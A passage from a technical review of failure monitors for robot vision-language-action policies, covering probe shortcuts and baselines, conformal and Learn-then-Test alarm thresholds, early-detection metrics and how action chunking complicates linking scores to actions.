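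The fraction t/T runs from 0 to 1 in every episode, so it doesn't reflect the difference in length between successes and failures. Its low figure therefore doesn't show that time was uninformative. The raw timestep would have been a stronger baseline, because few successes lasted beyond timestep 150. The paper lists a second time baseline, the fraction of the episode remaining, but this equals 1 − t/T, so a linear probe must get the same result from it.

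### A baseline that uses only the task and the time

In one study, a baseline that used no activations or images outperformed the probe. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, changed OpenVLA's instruction partway through each of 285 LIBERO-Goal episodes. The robot followed the new instruction in only 35% of episodes. In most of the others it stalled, and in 23 it completed a task it was no longer supposed to do.

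The probe was trained to predict which of the ten goals the robot would eventually reach. The monitor's score is high when the probe assigns some forbidden goal a higher probability than every allowed one. The evaluation tested how well this score, taken 60 timesteps after the instruction changed, detected episodes in which the robot would not comply.

Whether the robot complied with a switch between tasks depended heavily on which two tasks were involved. It followed one switch 0 out of 24 times and another all 24 times. It also complied less often when the switch came later. Srivastava and Aqlan built a baseline that uses only the pair of tasks and the timing of the switch. It scores an episode by how often the robot had ignored the same switch at the same point. The table gives AUROCs over all episodes and within a single switch, where the pair of tasks is constant.

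| Monitor | All episodes | Within a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of tasks and time of change only | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Goal probe, OpenVLA's last layer | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Separate probe on images and text | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Positions of the gripper and objects | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Success probe, OpenVLA's last layer | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Entropy of the action tokens | 0.77 | 0.59 |

Over all episodes, the goal probe scores 0.94, slightly below the baseline's 0.96. Within a switch, the probe scores 0.13 higher than the baseline, but the 95% interval for the paired difference runs from −0.01 to 0.26.

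The baseline had an unfair advantage because its rates came from the same episodes it scored. A simpler baseline that used only the pair of tasks fell from 0.91 to 0.87 when each episode was left out of the rate used to score it. So the probe may well add something, but the figure over all episodes is not evidence that it does.

The separate probe used DINOv2 features of the camera image and a count of the words in the current instruction. It trailed the goal probe by 0.02 within a switch, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.06. Reading OpenVLA's activations therefore gave no detectable benefit over reading its inputs. An operator could use either probe, but the lack of a detectable benefit matters to anyone who takes the result as evidence about what the policy represents.

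### Which task, which words, which position?

When some tasks fail more often than others, a probe can partly predict failure by recognizing the task. In the SimplerEnv tests of *SAFE*, the π0 reproduction succeeded in 80% of attempts to close a drawer but 40% of attempts to put an apple in one. A score equal to the current task's failure rate would contain no information about individual attempts, yet its AUROC over all four tasks of each robot would be 0.69 for one robot and 0.73 for the other.

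SAFE-MLP reached 0.895 on the familiar SimplerEnv tasks, well above these figures. Its 0.848 on new tasks can't come from task identity, because each robot had only one unseen task per split. Task identity can't predict failure in the real-robot data either, because every task has as many failures as successes.

Even where task labels are useless, a probe may depend on signs of progress specific to its training tasks. Zhang and colleagues also tested π0.5 on the RobotWin benchmark, where the probe's R² was 0.87 on held-out episodes of known tasks but −0.85 on new tasks, far worse than always guessing the average. On a third benchmark, CALVIN, the R² for OpenVLA fell from 0.30 on known tasks to 0.04 on new ones. Probes may transfer better between the LIBERO-Goal tasks because those tasks share one scene.

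The wording of the instruction can mislead a probe in a more obvious way. Srivastava and Aqlan gave OpenVLA prohibitions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove". The robot carried out the forbidden task in 95 of 120 episodes and stalled in the other 25. The goal probe's output was much the same with or without "not" in the instruction, so the monitor raised an alarm in all 120 episodes, including the 25 in which the robot did nothing wrong. A rule that searches the instruction for the word "not" would have performed equally well.

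Activations can still carry information about the robot's task that the wording of the instruction doesn't. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) describes altered instructions that led a policy to perform a different task it had learned in training. A readout from the policy's prefix, the input that precedes the action, identified the task the robot performed in 34 of 45 cases, compared with 22 for the instruction's wording.

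Robot position may also predict failure, because some parts of the workspace are harder to reach or more crowded. *VoxelSBFL* (2026) proposes predicting failure from position alone, using a method from software debugging that can locate faulty code by finding the lines that failing tests run more often than passing tests do. *VoxelSBFL* replaces the lines with small cubes of space and looks for cubes that the arm moves through more often in failed attempts than in successful ones. For example, if the robot fails in 9 of 10 attempts where its arm moves behind a cupboard door, moving behind the door becomes a warning sign. An activation probe could pick up the same pattern, since the images show where the arm is.

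The available figures suggest that position explains only part of the signal. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, predictions from the robot's own state had an R² of 0.20, compared with 0.74 for π0.5. In Srivastava and Aqlan's tests, a probe given the exact positions of the gripper and the movable objects scored 0.79 within a switch, compared with 0.88 for the goal probe.

Position is also an unreliable cue when the set-up changes. *ProbeAct* (2026) describes a failure called a "phantom grasp", which occurs when the robot starts in a different pose or the camera has moved. The model, a successor of OpenVLA, identifies the right object but moves towards a location memorised from training. A probe that relied on absolute position would miss this failure, because the gripper is where it usually is. *ProbeAct* checks relative motion instead and steers the robot back to the object. Its largest gains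 in success came under changed starting poses and camera views, which fits this explanation, but success rates are only indirect evidence of what information a probe uses.

### Disturbed images and repeated episodes

Researchers often disturb the camera images to produce more failures, and a probe can learn to recognise the disturbance. In Mahato and Ren's experiments, OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 episodes with clean images and in 83 of 100 with a black rectangle over part of the image. A score that only detected the rectangle would have an AUROC of 0.71 over all 200 episodes. A probe could use the same shortcut on Podolinsky and colleagues' LIBERO-10 data, because most failures there come from the episodes with a partly blocked camera.

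This is less of a problem for Mahato and Ren's main result. The 0.972 comes from comparing moments within failed episodes, which all have the rectangle, so its presence can't distinguish one moment from another. But what the rectangle covers can change as the robot moves, and the probe might react to the gripper disappearing behind it. Because the probe stayed above chance on shifted images, Mahato and Ren conclude that it doesn't respond only to the rectangle, but that it may still respond to degraded images in general or to task progress.

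They also tried to test the probe on images with altered colours, but the robot never failed in 100 episodes. With clean images, it failed 43 times from the same starting states. Changing the colours is unlikely to have prevented all 43 failures, so one of the two counts may be wrong.

A bad train-test split can inflate results even without a disturbance. If researchers randomly assign 80% of OpenVLA's readings to training, each test reading has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of having at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. Neighbouring activations are 50 milliseconds apart and almost identical. If every reading in an episode gets the same label, a probe with thousands of weights can do well by recognising the episode.

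Assigning whole episodes to either training or testing prevents this, unless some episodes are nearly identical. That may have been the case in Mahato and Ren's matched runs, since two runs with the same starting state and disturbance could follow nearly the same path. For future work, Mahato and Ren recommend using different starting states for training and test episodes, and testing separately on new seeds, new tasks and new disturbances.

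### When the policy visits few states

A policy tends to repeat its behavior, which can make a probe look better than it is. If a robot only failed with its arm stretched out to the left, a probe for failure and a probe for arm position would make the same predictions on all of its episodes. More data from the same policy would not reveal the difference.

In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) studied this problem in a setting where the right answer is known at every step. The agent helps control a small machine with a few hidden states. In the simplest case, a sequence of 0s and 1s appears, and the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The agent chooses about half of the symbols, the rest are random, and the agent earns a reward if the final state is an accepted one. Allchin then trained a linear probe to predict the state from the agent's activations.

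If the agent keeps the machine in one state 90% of the time, a probe with 92% accuracy has learned very little. Allchin therefore measures recovery, the share of the possible improvement over the most common answer:

recovery = (accuracy − share of the most common state) / (1 − share of the most common state)

In this example it is (0.92 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.2.

Allchin also tested the trained networks on sequences of random symbols, which visit the states more evenly. With the agent's own behaviour, 106 of 153 machines had an average recovery below 0.5. With random symbols, 102 of these stayed below 0.5 and ten others fell below it. So in ten cases, the agent's behaviour had made its network seem to track the state better than it did. The effect was modest, but these agents already visited most states, and a robot policy that has learned a few fixed routines probably visits far fewer.

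Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, took the same precaution with networks that predict how a simulated scene will change. They trained their probes on separate episodes from a random policy, chosen to cover a wide range of states, and split the data by episode. They also compared each probe's error with that of a control probe trained on shuffled targets. This is more useful than swapping labels after training because it shows how large the error is when there is nothing to learn. In most conditions, the position error was at most 7% of the control's, while the velocity error ranged from 3% to 22%. If velocities are also harder to decode from VLAs, a slipping object may be harder to detect than one already on the floor.

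Random actions would not work well on a robot arm, because the gripper would rarely get near the pot. Human demonstrations or episodes from a different policy are more practical. Bhardwaj and colleagues already do this in part by training on demonstrations and testing on π0.5's own attempts. The policy's own episodes are still the right test data for a monitor, because they contain the states it will be used on, but supporting a claim about what the activations represent requires data from other sources.

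### Controls for each shortcut

Each shortcut suggests a baseline that uses nothing else and a comparison in which it can't help.

| Shortcut | Baseline to report | Comparison that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | A score equal to t | Same task and same timestep |
| Completed tasks | A detector of success | Only attempts that are still running |
| Task identity | Failure rate of each task in training | AUROC within each task, then averaged |
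| Wording | A keyword rule or word counts | Same instruction, different outcomes |
| Robot position | Joint angles or regions visited | New starting poses and camera views |
| Visual disturbance | A detector of the disturbance | Same disturbance in successes and failures |
| Repeated episodes | Label of the most similar training episode | Whole episodes and starting states kept apart |
| Few states visited | The most common answer | Episodes from another source |

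Every such comparison should include a probe on a general-purpose image encoder, to show how much of the result depends on access to the policy.

Most of these checks need only stored activations and the corresponding recordings, but testing new camera views, starting poses and disturbances requires new episodes. A practical way to control for elapsed time is to compute the AUROC at a few fixed moments, such as calls 10, 20 and 30, separately for each task and only among the attempts still running. Resampling whole episodes then gives the confidence intervals.

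The comparison becomes harder and less certain at later calls. If successes in a task take 35 calls on average, most have ended by call 40, and the rest are slow attempts that may look a lot like failures. With ten successes and ten failures per task, as in Bhardwaj and colleagues' real-robot tests, only two or three successes may be left by then. Researchers should therefore report how many successes and failures remain at each point.

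## When should a score raise an alarm, and is it early enough?

A live monitor compares its score with a threshold after every policy call, so a long episode offers many chances for a false alarm. Suppose each reading in a successful episode has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. If the readings were independent, the chance of at least one alarm in 50 calls would be

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92

A threshold that raises a false alarm on 5% of readings would interrupt 92% of successful episodes. To keep false alarms to 5% of episodes, the false alarm rate per reading would have to be about 0.1%.

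Real readings are correlated. If they came in blocks of ten identical values, an episode would have five independent chances of an alarm instead of 50, and the false-positive rate would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. If all 50 readings were identical, the rate would be 5%. In each case, an average of 2.5 readings per episode exceed the threshold, but correlation can concentrate them in a few episodes instead of spreading them over nearly all. The share of high readings therefore doesn't determine the false-positive rate.

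Requiring two high readings in a row would cut the rate from 92% to 11% if the readings were independent. If the readings came in blocks of ten identical values, the rule would change nothing, because every high reading would have a high neighbour.

### An AUROC of 0.972 and three alarms per episode

Mahato and Ren show that a probe can rank well and still not make a usable alarm. For the probe with the AUROC of 0.972 within failed episodes, they set a threshold at the 95th percentile of its readings in 100 undisturbed episodes. A warning began after two consecutive readings above the threshold and lasted three steps, and no new warning could start for five steps after that. Even so, the probe raised 3.32 warnings per undisturbed episode.

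The warnings covered 2.63% of all steps. Since each warning covered three steps, the average episode must have had about 380 steps, with a warning about every six simulated seconds. If the readings had been independent, the same rule would have produced only about 0.9 warnings per episode. The high readings evidently came in clusters, which made the two-in-a-row rule less effective.

The 3.32 figure is not a false-alarm rate, because 43 of the 100 undisturbed episodes failed and some of the warnings may have been right. Mahato and Ren don't report the successful episodes separately. The threshold also came from these episodes, so the count could differ on new ones. The AUROC is probably too high, since the training and test episodes shared tasks and starting states.

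The two figures are compatible because steps just before a failure are rare. A failed LIBERO-10 episode that runs to the time limit has about 518 steps, of which 16 count as "before the failure". Suppose a threshold catches 14 of those 16 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 502, which is 25 steps. Then only 14 of the 39 flagged steps, or 36%, are in the right period. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises this share over all thresholds. The probe's AUPRC was 0.352, far above the 0.03 or so expected from random ranking, but most of the steps it flagged would still have been outside the period before the failure.

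### A constant threshold on each episode's maximum

Conformal calibration avoids the problem of repeated chances by treating the whole episode as one observation. In the simplest version, researchers run the monitor on n successful episodes that they did not use for training and record the highest score in each. They sort these n maxima and use the k-th smallest as the threshold, with

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

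where α is the false-positive rate they are willing to accept.

With 19 successes and α = 10%, k is 18, so the threshold is the second-highest maximum. The maximum of a new successful episode is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 possible places among the other 19. It exceeds the threshold only in the top two places, so the chance of a false alarm is 2/20, or 10%. Correlation between readings within an episode doesn't matter because each episode contributes only its maximum. The argument requires the new episode to be *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that swapping them would not change any of the probabilities.

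A stricter target needs more successful episodes, because no threshold qualifies if k is larger than n. A 5% target requires at least 19. Podolinsky and colleagues had only 12 to 14 per run on their real robot, which ruled out any target below about 7%.

The guaranteed 10% false-alarm rate is also an average over all the calibration sets that researchers might have collected. With 19 successes, the actual rate for a particular threshold typically differs from 10% by six or seven percentage points. The guaranteed rate is an average over tasks too, so if ten tasks contributed equally many successes, a monitor could meet the target while raising an alarm in every success of one task and in none of the others. The method doesn't use failures, so a monitor that outputs random numbers gets the same guarantee as a good one.

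### SAFE's threshold changes over time

A constant threshold doesn't suit SAFE-MLP well, because its score is a running sum. The threshold would have to be high enough for the end of a long successful episode, and the score would take a long time to reach it in a failing one. *SAFE* therefore uses a threshold that varies over time, called a functional conformal band:

threshold at time t = μ_t + h_t

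Here μ_t is the average score of the successful calibration episodes at time t, and h_t is a margin that is wider where those scores vary more. The method sets the margin's overall size by measuring how far each of these episodes' scores rises above the average, relative to the usual spread, and choosing a level that about 1 − α of the episodes never exceed. This is essentially the same ranking argument, applied to each episode's largest deviation instead of its largest score.

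Suppose successful episodes have an average score of 2 at call 10, with a spread of 0.5, and an average of 8 at call 40, with a spread of 2. If the threshold is two spreads above the average, it is 3 at call 10 and 12 at call 40. A score of 5 would then raise an alarm at call 10, whereas with a constant threshold of 12 the alarm would come much later.

If a new successful episode is exchangeable with the calibration successes, its score stays below the band for the whole episode with probability 1 − α. Like the constant threshold, the band provides no guarantee about missed failures.

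For a score that does not accumulate, the band may be the worse choice. Podolinsky and colleagues applied both methods to VLA-TuG with a target of 20% false alarms. On familiar LIBERO-X tasks, the false-positive rates were similar, at 19.2% for the constant threshold and 18.0% for the band. But the constant threshold caught 72.9% of failures by the time they began, while the band caught 54.4%.

### Learn-then-Test also bounds late detections

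An operator who worries about broken equipment probably cares more about missed failures than about false alarms. Podolinsky and colleagues let the user set a maximum false-positive rate α and a minimum early true-positive rate β, which is the share of failures that trigger an alarm no later than the onset. To find a threshold that meets both targets, they use Learn-then-Test, a general statistical method by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues. This method accepts a threshold only if the calibration data make it very unlikely that the threshold misses a target.

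1. List 181 candidate thresholds between 0 and 1.
2. For each candidate, count the successful calibration episodes with an alarm and the failed ones without an alarm by the onset.
3. Calculate how likely such a low count of false alarms would be if the true false-positive rate were α, and how likely such a low count of late or missed detections would be if the true early true-positive rate were β. Keep the larger of the two probabilities.
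4. Starting from 40 different points in the list, move from lower to higher thresholds. Accept each one for which this probability is at most 0.0025, and stop at the first that fails.
5. Of the accepted thresholds, use the one that caught the most calibration failures in time. If there are none, abstain.

The limit of 0.0025 is a total error of 10% divided among the 40 starting points. It prevents a bad threshold from passing by luck because the method tries so many. The resulting guarantee is stronger than the conformal one. With a probability of at least 90% over the choice of calibration episodes, the threshold meets both targets on new episodes exchangeable with them.

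This promise requires a lot of evidence. With 80 calibration successes and a true false-positive rate of 20%, we would expect 16 false alarms. The chance of six or fewer would be 0.0018, and of seven or fewer, 0.0053. To pass for a 20% target, a threshold can therefore produce at most six false alarms, or 7.5% of the successes. For a 10% target, the limit is one. The 14 successes from the real robot are too few to certify a target below 35%, even for a threshold with no false alarms.

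Podolinsky and colleagues tested the method in 14 runs on LIBERO-X, each with 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures for calibration. The table shows how many runs produced a threshold and how many of those met each target on new tasks.

| Maximum false-positive rate | Minimum early true-positive rate | Runs with a threshold | False-positive target met on new tasks | Early-detection target met on new tasks |
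|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none possible | 0 of 14 | – | – |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

On familiar tasks, every run that produced a threshold met both its false-positive and early-detection targets. The method abstained, setting no threshold, in all 14 runs at the 10% false-positive target and in four to seven runs at the others. These abstention rates depend partly on how the researchers chose the early-detection targets. For each false-positive target, they searched for the highest early-detection target that at least half of the runs could certify. A user who needed 80% of failures caught in time, with false alarms in at most 20% of successes, would see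 more abstentions.

### Why the bounds fail on new tasks

All three methods assume that new episodes are exchangeable with the calibration episodes. A new task breaks this assumption, and the false alarm rate then has no guaranteed limit. Suppose successful episodes on the calibration tasks have maximum scores between 0.2 and 0.6, and the threshold is 0.55. If the robot has to reach into an unfamiliar cupboard, the maximum scores might lie between 0.5 and 0.8 even when it succeeds, and most successes would then trigger an alarm.

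Gu and colleagues calibrated the band in *SAFE* on familiar tasks and tested it on new ones. The false-positive rate stayed close to the target in two of the five settings but exceeded it in the other three, including the real robot. Podolinsky and colleagues found larger discrepancies. With the constant threshold on new LIBERO-X tasks, false alarms occurred in 37.2% of successful episodes when the target was 20%, and in 69.8% when the target was 40%.

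Learn-then-Test met its false-positive target on new tasks in 40–86% of the runs with a threshold. For the same targets, the constant threshold did so in at most 21% of runs and the band in at most 29%. (The abstract gives 21% as the maximum for both, but the full results show 29% for the band at the 15% target.)

This advantage seems to come from the safety margin rather than from robustness to new tasks. In the two rows below, taken from the full comparison, Learn-then-Test has twice the target of the constant threshold.

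| Method and false-positive target | False alarms, familiar tasks | Caught in time, familiar tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Caught in time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn-then-Test, 20% | 10.4% | 58.1% | 15.5% | 37.0% |
| Constant threshold, 10% | 9.3% | 53.4% | 15.6% | 35.3% |

The two alarms behave almost identically. An operator could get similar behaviour by calibrating a constant threshold for 10% and telling everyone to expect 20%, but without the formal bound on missed failures. The comparison slightly favours Learn-then-Test because its figures cover only the seven runs in which it did not abstain.

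On familiar tasks, Podolinsky and colleagues write that the constant threshold met its target false-positive rate in only 57–71% of runs. But the threshold guarantees that rate only on average, and the averages were close to or below the targets: 9.3% for a target of 10%, 25.1% for 25% and 37.6% for 40%. A method that is right on average will exceed its target in many individual runs. Someone who has to rely on a single calibration would still prefer a stronger guarantee than one that holds on average.

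Fourteen runs are too few to estimate rates precisely. Six of them share two sets of new tasks, so the results on new tasks come from only ten different sets.

### How likely is an alarm to be right?

When an alarm sounds, the operator wants to know how likely the robot is to fail. That depends partly on the *prevalence* of failure, the share π of all episodes that fail. The false-positive rate alone isn't enough to work it out, because it describes only successful episodes.

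Out of N episodes, π·N fail, and a share TPR (the true-positive rate) of these trigger an alarm. The other (1 − π)·N succeed, and a share FPR (the false-positive rate) of these trigger one too. The probability that an alarm is right is the number of correct alarms divided by the number of all alarms, and N cancels out:

P(failure given an alarm) = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

Suppose a well-tested robot fails in 2% of its attempts, and the monitor catches 80% of failures with a false-positive rate of 10%. In 1,000 attempts, the monitor catches 16 of the 20 failures and raises false alarms on 98 of the 980 successes, so only 16 of its 114 alarms (14%) are right. If the same monitor ran on a robot that failed in 58% of its attempts, about as often as in the LIBERO-X data, 92% of the alarms would be right.

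Podolinsky and colleagues turn their two targets into a lower bound on this probability. They replace the true-positive rate with its guaranteed minimum β and the false-positive rate with its guaranteed maximum α. For β = 35% and α = 20%, with the prevalence in their data, at least 71% of alarms should be right. If only 2% of attempts failed, the same guarantee would give

0.02 × 0.35 / (0.02 × 0.35 + 0.98 × 0.20) = 3.4%

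The 71% bound therefore depends as much on how often the robot fails on this benchmark as on the monitor. For the targets of 15% and 15%, the bound is 58%, which equals the prevalence of failure, so a monitor that raised alarms at random would do equally well. The actual results were much better than the bounds. With the targets of 20% and 35%, 90% of alarms were right on familiar tasks and 81% on new ones.

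The bound also needs an estimate of π, which can be wrong for new tasks if they are harder or easier than the calibration tasks. On new tasks, the bound held in every run that had a threshold for false-positive targets up to 30%, in eight of ten runs at 40%, and in seven of ten at 50%. Podolinsky and colleagues say that using the new tasks' own failure rate removes most of the misses. It did so at the 40% target, where the bound then held in all ten runs, but at the 50% target the bound held in six runs instead of seven.

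Rare failures make calibration harder too. If 2% of episodes fail, a monitor that catches 80% of failures needs a false-positive rate of about 1.6% for half of its alarms to be right. To reach that rate, the constant threshold would need at least 61 successful calibration episodes, and Learn-then-Test would need more than 360 with no false alarms among them. Successes are easy to collect with such a reliable robot, but recording 100 failures, about as many as Podolinsky and colleagues used in each run, would take around 5,000 attempts.

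### Does the alarm come before the failure?

Podolinsky and colleagues measure early detection by averaging the early true-positive rate over false-positive rates from 0 to 40%. This equals the area under the curve of early true-positive rate against false-positive rate over that range, divided by 0.4. They stop at 40% because they consider a monitor with more false alarms impractical.

A random early alarm scores 20% on this measure. If a monitor picks a random share p of all episodes and raises the alarm at the first call, the early true-positive rate and the false-positive rate are both p, and the curve is a straight diagonal. The area under it from 0 to 0.4 is a triangle:

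(0.4 × 0.4 / 2) / 0.4 = 0.08 / 0.4 = 20%

Over the full range from 0 to 1, the same diagonal would give the familiar 50%. The table shows the results in percent.

| Test | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, new tasks | SAFE-LSTM, new tasks | SAFE-MLP, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 75.1 | 47.9 | 34.9 | 39.9 |
| GR00T, LIBERO-10 | 70.5 | 47.4 | 51.2 | 39.2 |
| GR00T, LIBERO-X, single tasks held out | 67.9 | 40.2 | 40.4 | 42.3 |
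| GR00T, LIBERO-X, new combinations | 67.0 | 47.0 | 41.2 | 46.2 |
| GR00T, LIBERO-X, new skills | 67.8 | 39.0 | 30.1 | 23.5 |
| GR00T, real robot | 47.6 | 25.8 | 25.1 | 20.2 |

In simulation, VLA-TuG gives some early warning on new tasks, though much less than on familiar ones. On LIBERO-X, it outperforms SAFE-LSTM most on new skills, by 8.9 points. The paper describes this gap as 30%, which is a relative figure.

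On the real robot, VLA-TuG's 25.8 on a new task is only 5.8 points above a random early alarm, out of a possible 80. The standard deviation between splits is 11.6 points. There were 40 splits, but they held out only eight different tasks, so the standard error is perhaps around four points. That makes it hard to say whether the monitor gives any useful early warning on a new real-world task. (With so few calibration successes, the real-robot curves start at a false-positive rate of about 8%. If the missing part counted as zero, a random early alarm would score 19.2 instead of 20, so this hardly affects the comparison.)

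A monitor that scores near 20 may still have information about failure. SAFE-MLP's score starts near zero and builds up, so it may detect many failures only after their onset, when detections no longer count. A random monitor that raised its alarms at random times would score below 20, because some of its alarms would also come too late.

Moving the onsets two seconds later added only about two points to VLA-TuG's area on new LIBERO-X tasks, so most of the failures it did not catch in time were not caught shortly afterward either. The same shift raised the area of STAC, which compares successive action plans, from 36.4 to 53.2 with π0.5 on new LIBERO-10 tasks. This would be expected if the policy's plans often become inconsistent just after a mistake, when an alarm is useful for stopping the robot but too late to prevent the mistake.

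The early true-positive rate also doesn't measure how much time an alarm leaves to respond. An alarm one call before the onset counts as much as one ten seconds before, but it leaves only 0.4 seconds in simulation and 0.12 on the real robot. That might be enough for an automatic stop, but not for a person who has to notice the alarm and take over.

### Average detection times can mislead

One could instead report how long before the failure the alarm came, but a long lead time is not always a good sign. Mahato and Ren measured lead time for six monitors on images with a black rectangle, in runs where the robot received a dummy action during each warning. The two best monitors had AUROCs of about 0.81, and their warnings came an average of 164 and 182 steps before the failure. The other four had AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.61, and their average lead times were 335 to 430 steps. The weaker monitors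 probably had longer lead times because they raised alarms more or less at random, and most moments in an episode are long before the failure. Even 182 steps is about nine simulated seconds, although the probe was trained with only the last second before a failure labelled as positive.

In *SAFE*, Gu and colleagues compare the average detection time with the average time at which a person would say the robot had failed. They conclude that their monitors can detect failures early and potentially before they happen. But averages can hide late alarms. Suppose one failure begins 20% of the way through an episode and the alarm comes at 50%, while in another episode the failure begins at 80% and the alarm comes at 30%. The average alarm then comes at 40%, before the average failure at 50%, even though the first alarm was late.

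Bhardwaj and colleagues report how many failures each monitor had caught by four points in their simulated episodes, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Monitor | By 25% | By 50% | By 75% | By 100% | Average detection time | With misses counted as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% | 0.53 | 0.66 |
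| Robometer, as released | 1% | 8% | 21% | 33% | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% | 0.56 | 0.68 |

The progress probe had detected fewer than one in five failures by halfway through the episode, and it missed 36% entirely. SAFE-LSTM was the fastest monitor up to the halfway point, but SAFE-MLP had detected the most failures by the end.

The progress probe starts slowly because its score is reading + t/μ − 1. The reading should stay near or below 1, its value at the start of a task, which keeps the score near or below t/μ, the elapsed time as a fraction of an average successful run. With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor could hardly raise an alarm before 30% of an average successful run had passed, even if the robot failed in the first second.

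The last column of the table is an estimate that does not appear in the paper. Bhardwaj and colleagues average detection times over detected failures only, so the estimate adds the missed failures by counting each as detected at time 1, as *SAFE* does. For the progress probe, this gives 0.64 × 0.60 + 0.36 × 1 = 0.74. The estimate assumes that the average detection times and the detection rates come from the same thresholds, which the paper doesn't make entirely clear.

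If misses are left out, Robometer as released looks faster than SAFE-MLP, at 0.67 compared with 0.75. Under the *SAFE* rule, which counts misses, it is the slowest of the five monitors because it misses two-thirds of the failures. Leaving out misses can make a monitor look fast when it reacts only to the most obvious failures.

Neither rule shows whether an alarm came before the mistake. An alarm at 50% of the episode is early enough if the failure begins at 60%, but too late if it begins at 20%. Bhardwaj and colleagues marked by hand when each failure occurred, so they could calculate the early true-positive rate from their existing data.

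## Does a score say anything about the next action?

An alarm can come in time even if its score is unrelated to the robot's next movement. Connecting a score to a movement requires knowing which images the score reflects and which policy call planned the movement.

### A slip in the middle of a chunk

In Podolinsky and colleagues' simulated set-up, each call to GR00T takes 54 milliseconds and produces eight actions, which together last 400 milliseconds. Suppose the same policy controlled a physical arm that stood still during each call, and the gripper lost its grip on a pot 50 milliseconds into a set of eight actions.

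| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The cameras take images and the first call begins |
| 54 ms | The first reading and the first chunk are ready, and the arm starts moving |
| 104 ms | The pot slips |
| 454 ms | The chunk ends, the cameras take new images and the second call begins |
| 508 ms | The second reading and the second chunk are ready |

The first reading is ready before the chunk runs, so a monitor could stop the arm before it moves. That reading may be high if the grasp already looked unstable, but it can't reflect the slip, which happens later. The earliest reading that can reflect the slip arrives 404 milliseconds after it, because the rest of the chunk takes 350 milliseconds and the next call takes 54. In the meantime, the arm executes seven more actions that were planned for an arm holding the pot. If the arm was holding the pot 20 centimetres above the table, the pot lands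 about 200 milliseconds after the slip, before that reading arrives.

The delay would be 454 milliseconds for a slip at the start of the chunk and 54 for one at the end, or 254 on average. In a simulator that pauses during calls, the slip shown in the table would reach the cameras after 350 simulated milliseconds, and the call would add no simulated time.

The second reading comes after the slip but before the robot executes the second chunk, which comes from the same call. But a probe on the backbone can't show which actions that chunk contains, because the chunk's random starting numbers enter only after the backbone has run. If the policy drew 16 chunks from the same images, some good and some bad, the backbone reading would be identical for all 16, so the probe can rate the situation but not the individual chunk. A probe on the action expert could in principle distinguish the chunks.

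### Which call does an action belong to?

In the example, each action belongs to exactly one call. Many robots execute their chunks in more complicated ways.

The simplest complication is that the robot executes only part of each chunk. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025), π0.5 plans 50 actions per call, and the baseline that pauses for each call executes 25 of them. The calls at timesteps 0 and 25 both plan an action for timestep 30, and the robot executes the one from the newer call. The action still belongs to one call, but a probe that averages over all 50 positions in the action expert gives half its weight to actions the robot will never execute.

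*Temporal ensembling* breaks the link to a single call. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, run the policy at every timestep and average all the actions that recent calls have planned for the current moment. The weights are

wᵢ = exp(−m · i)

where i = 0 is the oldest prediction and m is a constant. With chunks of four actions and m = 0.1, the oldest call contributes 29% of the executed action and the newest 21%. After a slip, the newest reading can reflect it at once, but 79% of the next action still comes from images taken before it. The action becomes fully up to date only at the fourth call.

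Such an action has no single reading. A researcher could average the readings with the same weights, but that can mislead too. If one call produces a path above an obstacle and another produces a path below it, both paths may be fine and both readings low, but their average sends the arm into the obstacle.

Other robots use *asynchronous* inference, meaning they keep moving while the policy computes, which avoids pauses between chunks. In Black, Galliker and Levine's tests, π0.5 ran at 50 timesteps per second and a call took about six timesteps. A call that begins at timestep 25 therefore delivers its chunk around timestep 31. Until then, the robot executes the rest of the previous chunk.

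Switching to the new chunk as soon as it arrives can make the robot jerk, because the two plans may differ. *Real-time chunking* instead fixes the first six actions of the new chunk to those the robot will have executed by then, and pulls the following ones towards the old plan. The strength of this pull is 1 for the fixed actions. With 25 actions executed per call, it falls to 0.88 at timestep 31, 0.49 at timestep 35 and 0.04 at timestep 45. The robot executes this chunk's actions for timesteps 31 to 55, and the old plan influences 19 of these 25. Those 19 actions come from the new call, but they partly reflect images half a second older than the ones it received.

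| How the robot executes chunks | Call that an executed action belongs to |
|---|---|
| Whole chunks, one after another | The latest call |
| The first part of each chunk | The latest call, though earlier calls also planned that moment |
| Temporal ensembling | No single call |
| Asynchronous, simple switch | The previous call until the new chunk arrives, then the new one |
| Asynchronous, real-time chunking | As above, but the previous chunk shapes many of the new actions |

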